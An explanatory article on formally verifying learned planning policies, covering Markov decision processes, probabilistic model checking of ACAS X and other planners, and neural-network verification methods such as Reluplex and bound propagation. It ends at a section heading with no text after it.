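# Formal verification of learned planning policies: can it certify behaviour in situations never tested?

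## What is a learned planning policy, and what would it mean to certify one?

A learned planning policy is a program that chooses what an aircraft, drone or robot does next. Engineers produce it by training instead of writing out its rules. It is usually a neural network, which is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the outputs look right on the training cases, but someone reading the numbers would have almost no idea what the policy will do in a case nobody has tried. Engineers can test more cases, but each test covers only the case they ran. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish statements about every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system, including behaviours that no test ever produced.

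A proof might replace tests that nobody can run. How far it can do so depends on what the model contains, so it helps to start by examining one model in detail. Aircraft collision avoidance is a standard benchmark for this kind of proof.

### One encounter as a Markov decision process

Two aircraft are flying on crossing tracks. One, the ownship, carries a collision-avoidance system; the other is the intruder. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, describe such an encounter with five quantities, which together make up the *state*: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the seconds left until they come within 500 ft of each other horizontally, and the advisory the system gave one second ago.

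The *action* is the advisory the system gives now. There are nine: "clear of conflict", which means no alert, "do not climb", "do not descend", and six orders to climb or descend at no less than 1,500 or 2,500 ft per minute. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A learned policy is a trained function that takes the current state, or an observation of it, and outputs an action.

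The system decides once per second, and between decisions the state changes partly by chance. In the model of Katz and colleagues, the intruder's vertical acceleration is one eighth of gravity upward, the same downward, or zero, each with probability one third. The ownship responds to its previous advisory rather than the current one, which adds a short delay. After any alert, it also has a 20% chance of accelerating the wrong way, as it might with a confused pilot.

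Suppose, for example, that the intruder is 300 ft above and descending at 20 ft per second, the ownship is level, 15 seconds remain, and the last advisory was to descend at 1,500 ft per minute or more. If neither aircraft changed its vertical rate, they would be at the same altitude after 15 seconds. One second later, the model allows nine possible states, one for each combination of three ownship accelerations and three intruder accelerations. In one state, with probability 1/6, the ownship has accelerated downward at a third of gravity, the intruder has held its rate, and the vertical gap is about 285 ft. In another, with probability 1/15, the ownship has accelerated upward instead and the gap is about 275 ft.

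A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The ownship's response depends on the previous advisory, so the state has to include that advisory.

To compute a good policy from an MDP, designers add rewards and penalties. Here a large penalty attaches to a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which means two aircraft within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time, and much smaller penalties attach to alerts, so that the system does not nag. Each state *s* and action *a* then gets a score:

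Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is over all next states, and the maximum is over all actions available in each one. A computer starts with arbitrary scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. In every state, the best policy picks the action with the highest score. The scores for a grid of states can be written as a lookup table.

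### How a policy is learned

Training can take the place of that calculation, or it can come after it.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties for their effects, and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes this in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning as optimisation from a sequence of trial and error. The method suits problems with too many states to list in a table. The designers end up with a policy that did well in the situations that arose in training, but they have no separately computed answer to check it against.

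In *imitation*, somebody first computes a good policy, and a network then learns to reproduce it from examples. The best-known case comes from the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015), the laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to TCAS II, the rule-based system that large commercial aircraft worldwide have had to carry since 2000. ACAS X replaces the rules with optimised tables of scores, which its designers compute on the ground by solving MDPs and then load onto the aircraft. Once per second, the software estimates where a nearby aircraft might be, as a weighted set of possible states, looks up the scores for each state, and selects the action with the best overall score.

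ACAS X is a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa for large commercial aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned ones. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, also lists versions for small drones and helicopters. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows ACAS Xa in place of the older system on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. This rule does not apply to unmanned aircraft.

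Researchers turned to neural networks because of a storage problem. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) deals with the ACAS Xu table for horizontal manoeuvres, which is used to advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Seven variables describe an encounter, and the grid has 120 million points with five scores each, making 600 million numbers. The full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 GB, while the older computers in certified aircraft need a representation smaller than about 120 MB.

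Julian and colleagues replaced the table with a network of about 600,000 parameters that maps the seven variables to the five scores. The network needs 2.4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. The obvious training method, which penalises the squared error in each score, gave accurate scores but a poor policy, because the best and second-best actions often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. The network kept the table's turn advisories in only 72–74% of the states that called for them. Raising the penalty for errors that lower the best action's score or raise the others' scores increased agreement to 90–94%.

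The network still chose a different action from the table at 2.02% of all grid points, or about 2.4 million. This did no visible harm in simulation. A later version, an array of 45 small networks that ran as fast as the table, had an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ over 10 million simulated encounters, against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the table. It reversed the direction of its advisories slightly more often. So the network copy performs about as well as the table on average, but it is a different policy, and evidence about the table does not automatically apply to it.

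These networks are research prototypes. The European approval of ACAS Xa does not cover them, and Julian and colleagues called neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics "unprecedented". The networks that Katz and colleagues analyse are also research prototypes. They come from VerticalCAS, a public project loosely based on the climb-and-descend logic of ACAS X. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 25 units, which is small even by the standards of 2018.

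### Testing, simulation, proof and certification

*Testing* means running the system in chosen cases and checking what happens. *Simulation* runs the cases inside a computer model, which makes it practical to run millions of them. Both are forms of sampling, so they can miss behaviour that occurs between the sampled cases. Katz and colleagues give a simple example. They plot their network's advisories over a slice of the state space, and one region appears as a solid block of "climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more". But a plot evaluates a finite number of points, and the network could give a different advisory between two of them. They therefore use a verification tool that analyses the whole region and finds which advisories the network might give anywhere inside it.

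*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from *falsification*, the search for an input that makes the system break its specification. Falsification is good at exposing bugs, but even a thorough search that finds none doesn't show that the system is safe, because it may have missed one.

*Formal verification* starts from a *property*, a precise statement that the system must satisfy. "The aircraft should avoid collisions" is too vague to prove, but "the probability of ever reaching an NMAC is below 0.01" is precise enough because the model defines every term. Model checking, a family of verification methods, explores all the executions of a model and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that violates it. On an MDP, it can also compute a probability.

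Some properties concern one decision, for example that the policy never orders a climb when the intruder is just above. Others concern the *closed loop* of policy and environment, in which each step's action affects the next step's input. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe, because small errors compound over a long run. An NMAC is a closed-loop event, so checking decisions one at a time cannot by itself rule it out.

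A verification method is *sound* if everything it declares safe is safe in the model its user supplied. A sound method may still fail to prove that a safe system is safe. The guarantee covers only the model, and Katz and colleagues state that theirs depends on the dynamics they assumed. If real crews responded the wrong way 40% of the time instead of the assumed 20%, the theorem would still be true of the model but would not apply to those crews.

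*Certification* is different from proof, although researchers often write "certify" where they mean "prove". The European Union's 2018 basic aviation regulation defines it as recognition, "based on an appropriate assessment" and through the issue of a certificate, that a product, part, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. An authority therefore has to judge the evidence: tests, analyses, records of how the developers worked, and possibly proofs. Even a flawless proof may not persuade the authority, which may doubt the model or have requirements that the proven property does not cover. Some of the requirements for learned systems do not exist yet, and EASA has published draft specifications on trustworthy AI for comment.

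Any such assessment needs a boundary, the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of stated conditions under which a system is designed and approved to work. EASA distinguishes an operational domain for the whole system, which covers matters such as geography and weather, from a more detailed ODD for the machine-learning component, which also guides what data the developers collect.

People have to choose the limits of an ODD, and they choose differently. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines the ODD of VerticalCAS by its state variables, with relative altitudes up to 1,500 ft either way and up to 60 seconds to the closest approach. Katz and colleagues analyse the same kind of system at relative altitudes up to 8,000 ft, but only up to 40 seconds before the aircraft lose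 horizontal separation. An intruder 3,000 ft above is therefore within the altitude limits Katz and colleagues use, but outside those in the 2026 paper.

### Four kinds of novelty

Whether a proof can certify behaviour in an untested situation depends on which of at least four meanings of "never tested" applies.

An *untested state* is a state inside the model that no test visited. In the encounter above, the engineers may have simulated gaps of 290 and 310 ft but never exactly 300 ft with these vertical rates and 15 seconds to go. Such states are normal. Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from executed VerticalCAS scenarios. They initially divided the four continuous variables into 100, 32, 32 and 60 intervals, which gives about 6.1 million boxes, so the data could not have reached every box even if every row fell in a different one. Their method rules out irrelevant combinations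 and lists the relevant boxes that remain empty. They add that visiting a box is a precondition for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it, since the policy may still go wrong elsewhere in the same box.

A *changed parameter* is a known quantity, such as wind or mass, whose value is outside those tested. Suppose a heavily loaded aircraft responds to a climb advisory by accelerating upward at a fifth of g, where the model assumes a third. The model includes this acceleration but has the wrong value for it.

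A *new environment of a known kind* is a new case from the same source as the cases already sampled. For example, a drone might train in a thousand randomly generated forests and then enter another forest from the same generator. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, so its definition covers only this kind of novelty. A real forest after a storm might fall outside the training distribution, and Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance outside it among the known weaknesses of learned robot policies.

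An *unmodelled situation* is one that the model cannot represent, such as an encounter with two intruders when the five variables used by Katz and colleagues describe only one. The policy can still produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues score each intruder separately and combine the scores, and in one simulation this method kept ten aircraft at least 5,564 ft apart. But a theorem about encounters between two aircraft does not cover encounters among three.

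The category an event falls into depends on the model. A 40-knot crosswind is an unmodelled situation if the equations have no term for wind, a changed parameter if they fix the wind at 10 knots, and an untested state if they let it range from 0 to 50 knots. The ODD doesn't settle the category either, because it can include conditions that the model leaves out. For example, an approval for busy airspace covers encounters with two intruders even if the equations describe only one.

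## How does probabilistic model checking put a number on a planner's risk?

A Markov decision process (MDP) allows a choice of actions in each state, and a policy specifies which one to take. Applying a policy therefore turns the MDP into a *Markov chain*, a model in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. In the encounter between two aircraft, the MDP has nine such sets for each state, one per advisory, and a collision-avoidance policy selects one of them.

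### From a policy to a probability

The chain that a policy produces in this way is its *induced Markov chain*. If π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, and T is the transition probability of the MDP, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

Tπ(s, s′) = T(s, π(s), s′)

The risk of the policy is the probability that this chain ever reaches a bad state, such as an NMAC. Let x(s) stand for that probability when the system starts in s. Then:

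- x(s) = 1 if s is a bad state
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a bad state
- x(s) = Σ Tπ(s, s′) · x(s′) otherwise, where the sum runs over all next states s′

There is one equation per state, and all of them are linear, so a computer can solve them together by ordinary algebra.

Suppose that two aircraft are in conflict. Under a given policy, each step resolves the conflict with probability 0.90, leaves it in place with probability 0.09 and ends in a collision with probability 0.01. Let P be the probability of ever colliding. The collision can come in this step, or it can come later if the conflict persists and the aircraft face the same odds again. So

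P = 0.01 + 0.09P

which gives P = 0.01/0.91, or about 0.0110. The resolved state contributes nothing, because no path leads from it to a collision. Without the rule that sets such states to zero, the equations would have no unique solution: a resolved conflict stays resolved, so its equation would read x = x, which every number satisfies.

Many requirements have a time limit. For these, let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state within k steps. With no steps left, x₀ is 1 in bad states and 0 everywhere else. For each further step, bad states stay at 1 and every other state gets

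xₖ(s) = Σ Tπ(s, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′)

In the example, the probability of a collision is 0.01 within one step, 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0109 within two, and 0.010981 within three. The values rise towards the probability of a collision with no limit on the number of steps.

This small difference can decide whether a system passes. The policy's probability of ever colliding is 0.0110, which violates the requirement that it stay below 0.01, even though no single step carries a risk above 0.01. Detecting the violation by simulation would take about 43,000 encounters, the number needed to shrink the 95% margin of error to the gap between 0.0110 and the 0.01 limit.

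For large models, tools often repeat the step-bounded recursion until the numbers barely change. This method, called *value iteration*, can stop too early. Suppose a conflict continues from step to step, with a one in ten million chance per step of a collision and the same chance of a resolution. The true probability of a collision is one half, but the first round of value iteration raises the estimate by only one ten-millionth, so a program that stops when changes fall below one millionth would return practically zero. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that the standard method is, strictly speaking, unsound. Their tool therefore also offers variants that guard against stopping too early, as well as exact arithmetic with fractions.

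### Writing the requirement down

Engineers usually state such requirements in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), a formal language that Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. A simple formula is

P<0.01 [ F NMAC ]

The formula means "the probability of eventually reaching a near mid-air collision is below 0.01". F means "eventually", and F≤40 means "within 40 steps". P=? is used in place of the bound to request the probability itself.

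A second formula uses ¬ for "not" and U for "until":

P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U goal ]

The formula means that the robot has at least a 99% chance of reaching its goal without hitting anything first. A drone that hovers in one safe spot forever would satisfy the first kind of formula but not the second, because it never reaches its goal. A designer cannot get the same effect just by adding a penalty to the rewards used in training. Gross (2026) explains in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that a penalty trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability.

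### Checking a policy and computing one

Engineers mainly use probabilistic model checking to check an existing policy or to find a new one. They check an existing policy by building its chain and checking the formula there. Finding a policy that satisfies the formula, given only the MDP, is called *policy synthesis*.

To synthesise a policy, the computer runs the recursion and takes, in each state, the action that gives the lowest value of the sum if the target is a bad state, or the highest if it is a goal. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, note that the best policy for simple reachability needs neither memory nor random choices. The same calculation also gives limits that hold for every policy. If the worst policy keeps the probability of a collision below 0.01, any learned policy that chooses from the same actions also stays below it,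 so it needs no separate check.

A second action in the conflict example shows why the calculation has to cover more than the next step. Suppose a gentler manoeuvre leads to a collision with probability 0.008, resolves the conflict with probability 0.50 and leaves it in place with probability 0.492. It is the safer choice for a single step. But repeating it until the conflict ends gives a collision probability of 0.008/0.508, or about 0.0157, against 0.0110 for repeating the original manoeuvre, because the aircraft stay in danger for longer. Synthesis therefore picks the original. If only two steps count, the best plan is the original manoeuvre followed by the gentler one, with a collision risk of 0.0107. When there is a deadline, the best action can depend on the time left, so the model has to include it.

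Two programs do most of this work. PRISM comes from Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, and its modelling language is widely used. With conflict as state 0, resolution as state 1 and collision as state 2, the first manoeuvre takes one line:

`[] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.09:(s'=0) + 0.01:(s'=2);`

The part before the arrow is the condition under which the line applies, and the rest lists each outcome with its probability. Storm, released as open-source software in 2017, reads the same language. In a 2019 competition between such tools, it solved more of the benchmark problems than its rivals, and generally faster. According to Hensel and colleagues, a model checker can return one of three results: the property holds, the property fails, or the computer has run out of time or memory.

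Interest has moved towards synthesis, especially in robotics. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software repeats the calculation as the map of the building changes. It also describes a planner for autonomous underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. In a real-world trial, the planner's policies outperformed the hand-designed ones already in use.

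### Querying a trained network state by state

Synthesis produces a policy along with a number for its risk, but training a network does not provide that number. If the environment is already finite, a program can calculate it by querying the network for its actions.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) build a Markov chain by querying the network at the initial state and adding every state that could follow, with its probability. They repeat this for each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then analyses the finished chain, which contains every state the policy can reach from the start, including those that no test visited. The procedure uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers and neurons does not matter.

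The analysis focused on policies that choose actions at random, so the chain has to weight each action by the probability that the policy takes it. If a policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain square with probability 0.2, that route contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of reaching the square. An earlier version of the approach, in a 2022 tool named COOL-MC, followed only the most probable action in each state. On a climbing game with falling objects, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the full calculation gave 1 for the same network choosing actions at random, as it was trained to do.

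The full calculation is also slower. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, the shortcut took 1.5 seconds and the full version took 1,325 seconds, and both gave a collision probability of 0.84 within 100 steps. The random policy could reach all 15,625 states of the environment, so building only the reachable part reduced the number of transitions but not the number of states.

Policies that always take the same action in the same state benefit more. A later paper, *COOL-MC* (2026), shows this by applying the method to a network that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The whole MDP has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The chain for checking whether any bridge ever fails has 27,856 states and less than half a percent as many transitions (227,468), and the check took under a minute. The probability of a failure was 3.55%, while analysis of the whole MDP showed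 that the best possible policy would bring it to zero. The trained policy almost never used up its maintenance budget, so it let bridges fail while money was still available.

The newest of these experiments, by Gross, has large language models write the weights of small networks directly, without training, and uses Storm to check the result. In one task, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger when it has fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states where they did no harm. When the language model edited the weights to agree better with a list of optimal actions, agreement rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker was enough to fix this.

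So a high rate of agreement with a good policy is weak evidence of how a learned policy behaves in closed loop. This also applies to the compressed ACAS Xu network, which differed from its lookup table at about 2% of grid points.

The taxi experiments also show that a check covers a network's behaviour only up to the point where the property ends. Gross took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and gave them a third job. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two-job and three-job models behave identically until the end of the second job. The original property ended there, so the first check could not reveal what the networks would do afterwards.

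These environments are small, with at most 16,496 states in the taxi experiments. The method requires a policy that decides from the current state alone and an environment with discrete states and actions. A real aircraft's altitude varies continuously, so someone has to divide it into discrete levels before applying the method.

### What the method found in ACAS X

The designers of ACAS X computed its tables from an MDP on a grid, so they had already divided altitude and vertical speed into discrete steps. This suited the system to probabilistic model checking. For *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), von Essen and Giannakopoulou, working at NASA's Ames Research Center, rebuilt an early version from published descriptions and checked its table. They had no access to the current version.

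The model covers the last 40 seconds before the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. A state consists of the altitude difference, up to 1,000 ft either way, the two aircraft's vertical rates, the previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it. After a new advisory to climb or descend at 1,500 ft per minute, the pilot has a 1/6 chance each second of starting to comply, and until then the aircraft's vertical rate varies at random.

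On the designers' grid, each of the three continuous quantities takes 21 values. Multiplying these by 13 combinations of advisory and pilot response and by 40 seconds gives 4,815,720 states. Since the aircraft's actual values rarely fall exactly on a grid point, the model splits the probability of each outcome among the surrounding points, giving more to the nearer ones.

PRISM could not express this sharing. It loaded a simplified version, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou gave up on the analysis after ten minutes and wrote their own program. Because time only runs down, their program needs only the values at 19 seconds to compute those at 20. It can discard the rest, which cuts memory use to 2.5%. With 101 values per quantity, the model grew to 535,756,520 states.

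The highest computed probability of an NMAC from any starting state was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. When the pilot always complied at once, it was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the risk in the model therefore comes from pilots who respond late or not at all.

The program also printed the most likely ways to collide even when the pilot responds promptly. In one, the ownship starts 1,000 ft below the intruder and climbs fast enough to pass well above it, so the system has no reason to alert. With 22 seconds left, the intruder begins to climb too, and the gap stops changing. Seven seconds later the system orders a descent, and then a steeper one. At that moment the intruder's climb slows, and the aircraft end up 100 ft apart. A random simulation would hardly ever produce this sequence.

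A second property concerned silence in the face of danger:

P=? [ F ( P=1 [ X COC ] ∧ P>0.1 [ F NMAC ] ) ]

X means "in the next step", ∧ means "and", and COC is "clear of conflict". The formula expresses the probability of reaching a state where the next advisory is certain to be "clear of conflict" although the chance of an NMAC exceeds 10%. Such states exist. When both aircraft are level and less than 100 ft apart in altitude, the system gives no alert in roughly the last 12 seconds. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou trace this to the penalties in the MDP. Each alert incurs a penalty, which presumably outweighs the benefit when the alert comes too late to help. From the most likely starting state, however, the probability of reaching such a state was only 0.3%.

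The third property was about alerts that stop and start again. In one example, the system orders a climb for two seconds, withdraws the order, and a second later orders a descent. The penalties may again be the cause. The policy was optimal for its scores, but those scores did not quite describe what pilots need. Switching directly from a climb to a descent incurs a large penalty, while cancelling the alert and issuing a new one incurs a smaller one.

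Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also tested how much the grid itself affected the results, averaging over encounters set up to make a collision likely. The same table had an NMAC probability of 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ on a grid with 41 values per quantity and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ on a much finer one. They then simulated the original equations without a grid 38.8 million times and put the probability between 2.48 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. The coarser grid overstated the risk by a factor of nearly two. That error is on the safe side, but the method doesn't guarantee that it always will be, because the computation is exhaustive only for the grid model, which approximates the continuous encounter.

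Recomputing the table on a finer grid did not automatically make it safer either. With the original penalties, the extra detail let the new tables score better overall by alerting less, but they had more NMACs. The designers would have to choose new penalties for the finer grid.

Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) took the analysis further in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*. They computed the probabilities of NMACs and of undesirable advisory sequences from every state of a chain that combines aircraft flight with ACAS X, and confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Both analyses came before the final standard, so their figures describe the versions each team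 analysed. The figures also apply only to the table, since a neural network that imitates it induces a different chain.

### A planner for two ageing satellites

The recursion that a collision-avoidance system uses to plan seconds ahead also works over years. GRACE-FO is a pair of satellites that measure changes in the Earth's gravity. Air resistance slowly pulls them down, by an amount that depends on solar activity, and they have little fuel for climbing back up. *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) models the mission from May 2018 to December 2029 as an MDP with one decision a month. It divides altitudes between 300 and 500 km into 1,500 bands and the 5 kg of fuel into 500 levels, which makes 750,000 combinations. The model also tracks the time since the last manoeuvre.

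The satellites must never drop below 300 km or manoeuvre more often than every three months. Rommel and colleagues first ignore this requirement and compute the plan with the highest scientific value, working backwards from the last month to the first. They then compute the probability that it meets the requirement and accept the plan if that probability is high enough. If the probability is too low, the method as described has no step for finding a safer plan.

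They report an almost zero probability of falling below 300 km and a 95% chance of ending above 425 km. One reason to treat these figures with care is that the printed formula for safety takes the best action in every state instead of the action the plan prescribes, so it gives the safety of the safest possible plan. The plan they chose could do worse, and a guarantee for it has to be calculated from the actions it prescribes. The gap may be small, since both safety and good data favour high orbits.

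The second problem is that two of the reported results cannot come from the same distribution. Rommel and colleagues give an average final altitude of 410 km under uncertainty, but if 95% of outcomes lie above 425 km and almost none below 300 km, the average must be at least about 419 km. The 410 km figure may instead summarise a few best and worst cases without weighting them by probability.

### The size of the model and the source of its numbers

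Every extra variable multiplies the number of states, a problem known as *state-space explosion*. In the ACAS X model, a second intruder would add another altitude and another vertical rate. Even if both intruders arrived at the same moment, the number of states would grow from 4.8 million to about 2.1 billion.

Compact ways of storing a model can help with large state spaces. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a Bluetooth analysis with more than 10¹⁰ states, which succeeded because communication protocols have a very regular structure. A neural network's decisions may lack that regularity. Building only the reachable part of the chain also helps, but less so when random events can take the system to almost any state, as in the grid world with moving obstacles.

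The other limitation is that somebody has to supply the transition probabilities, which a faster computer would not help with. In the conflict example, if conflicts persist with probability 0.50 instead of 0.09 while the risk of a collision in each step stays at 0.01, the probability of ever colliding rises from 0.0110 to 0.02. In the ACAS X analysis, the pilot's response alone accounted for a factor of 30,000.

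The supplied numbers vary in quality. Rommel and colleagues take theirs from official forecasts of solar activity. For the bridges, *COOL-MC* uses stay-cable deterioration rates from an earlier study for the middle of the condition scale and adds new values to extend the scale at both ends. The 3.55% failure probability is correctly calculated from those rates, but a bridge that deteriorates differently has a different risk.

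The problem remains even when the model is built from real cases. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a learned policy for treating sepsis in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in that model. Further analysis showed that it relied mainly on the doses a patient had already received and much less on the patient's changing condition. Gross warns that such a policy could fail on patients unlike those in the data, a risk that the survival probability does not reflect.

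## What can be proved about a neural controller, for one decision and over a bounded time?

Probabilistic model checking queries the network once for each state on a finite list. Covering the continuous range of altitudes and speeds between those states requires analysing the network's internal structure over whole regions of inputs at once. Researchers first did this for single decisions, then for sequences of decisions.

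### One decision over a region of inputs

Checking one decision requires a network, a region X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The network passes if no input in X produces an output in Y. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. X contains the sensor readings for that situation and every reading that differs from them by a limited amount of noise. Y contains the outputs that would send the robot forward. A proof covers every reading in X. It needs no model of how the robot moves, because it concerns only the action the network chooses.

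Most networks in this field consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights to get a number z, and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If the sign of z were known for every unit, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming could determine whether an unsafe output is possible. The difficulty is that there are too many combinations of signs to check one by one. Each ACAS Xu network in the standard benchmark has six hidden layers of 50 units, and 300 units with two possible signs each give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

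*Constraint solving* searches through these cases without listing them all. The verifier writes the network, the region and the unsafe set as constraints and looks for an input that satisfies all of them. Such an input is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and others published in 2017, made this practical for the ACAS Xu networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It initially allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, and repairs these inconsistencies one by one. It splits a unit into its positive and negative cases only if repairs to that unit keep failing, and many units never need a split.

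Its developers tried it on ten properties, which are still a common benchmark. One is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, almost straight ahead, and flying fast towards the ownship.

### Bounding the output

*Bound propagation* works through the network layer by layer and computes limits that the outputs cannot exceed. These limits over-approximate the set of possible outputs. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, the network is safe on the region. If it does, the network's safety is still undetermined, because the overlap may consist only of outputs that the network can never produce.

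Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as a bound that lies entirely inside the unsafe set. This condition detects only regions where every input is unsafe, so a network can fail on some inputs without meeting it. Proving safety therefore requires showing that the bound and the unsafe set do not overlap.

A network with one input and two units shows how the bounds can be too loose. Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x anywhere in [−1, 1], and suppose that outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. Plain interval arithmetic gives:

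- ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]
- ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1]
- y therefore lies in [0, 2]

This range overlaps the unsafe set, although y is the absolute value of x and its true maximum is 1. The intervals treat the two units as independent, but both depend on the same x, and one can reach 1 only when the other is 0.

Splitting the region at x = 0 gives the right answer. For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. Since y can't reach 1.5 in either half, the network is safe on the whole region. Verifiers alternate between bounding and splitting in this way until every piece has an answer, a method known as *branch and bound*.

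Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1. This technique, called *linear relaxation*, tracks how each bound depends on the input. In a large network, the lines still leave a gap between the bound and the true output of every unit whose sign is undecided, and the verifier has to split there.

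Splitting also causes the exponential running time. Halving the range of each of five inputs makes 32 pieces, and halving them all again makes 1,024. Splitting on units doubles the number of cases each time, so 20 undecided units can give more than a million. The problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method takes exponential time on the worst networks. The practical tools succeed because most cases contradict each other or can be settled early with a loose bound.

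### How the tools perform

Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on an ACAS Xu property and on policies for control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Many tools performed about equally on ACAS Xu. On the other policies, tools that propagate bounds began to outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

They also compared methods for a harder task, mapping all the inputs that lead to an unsafe output. For a vertical collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, without including any safe inputs. A sampling-based method found about as much in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Engineers can use these approximate maps to decide where to retrain a policy, but the maps cannot support a safety proof because they miss about a tenth of the unsafe region.

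The main public comparison of these tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. α,β-CROWN runs linear relaxation on graphics processors, tunes the slopes of the lines and splits units where necessary.

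A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. This check has borderline cases because computers round numbers. The organisers tightened it in 2026; earlier editions had accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated region, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct.

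### Why checking single decisions is not enough

A common property to prove about one decision is *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same advice for every input within a small distance of a chosen one. No useful policy can have this property everywhere. If it advises a left turn in some states and a right turn in others, there is a boundary between them where a tiny change in the input changes the advice.

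In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues tested this on networks trained from an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The networks matched the original table's advice in 94.4% of states. The check left out the areas around the table's decision boundaries and sampled about 1% of the remaining regions, but the networks were still not robust everywhere. The team then analysed the networks together with a model of the aircraft's motion and found that they never led to a collision.

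If a network outputs a strong left turn where the table gives a weak one, it fails a local check, but the aircraft may still pass at a safe distance. Passing every local check does not rule out a collision either, so a proof about collisions has to cover the closed loop.

### Many decisions in one formula

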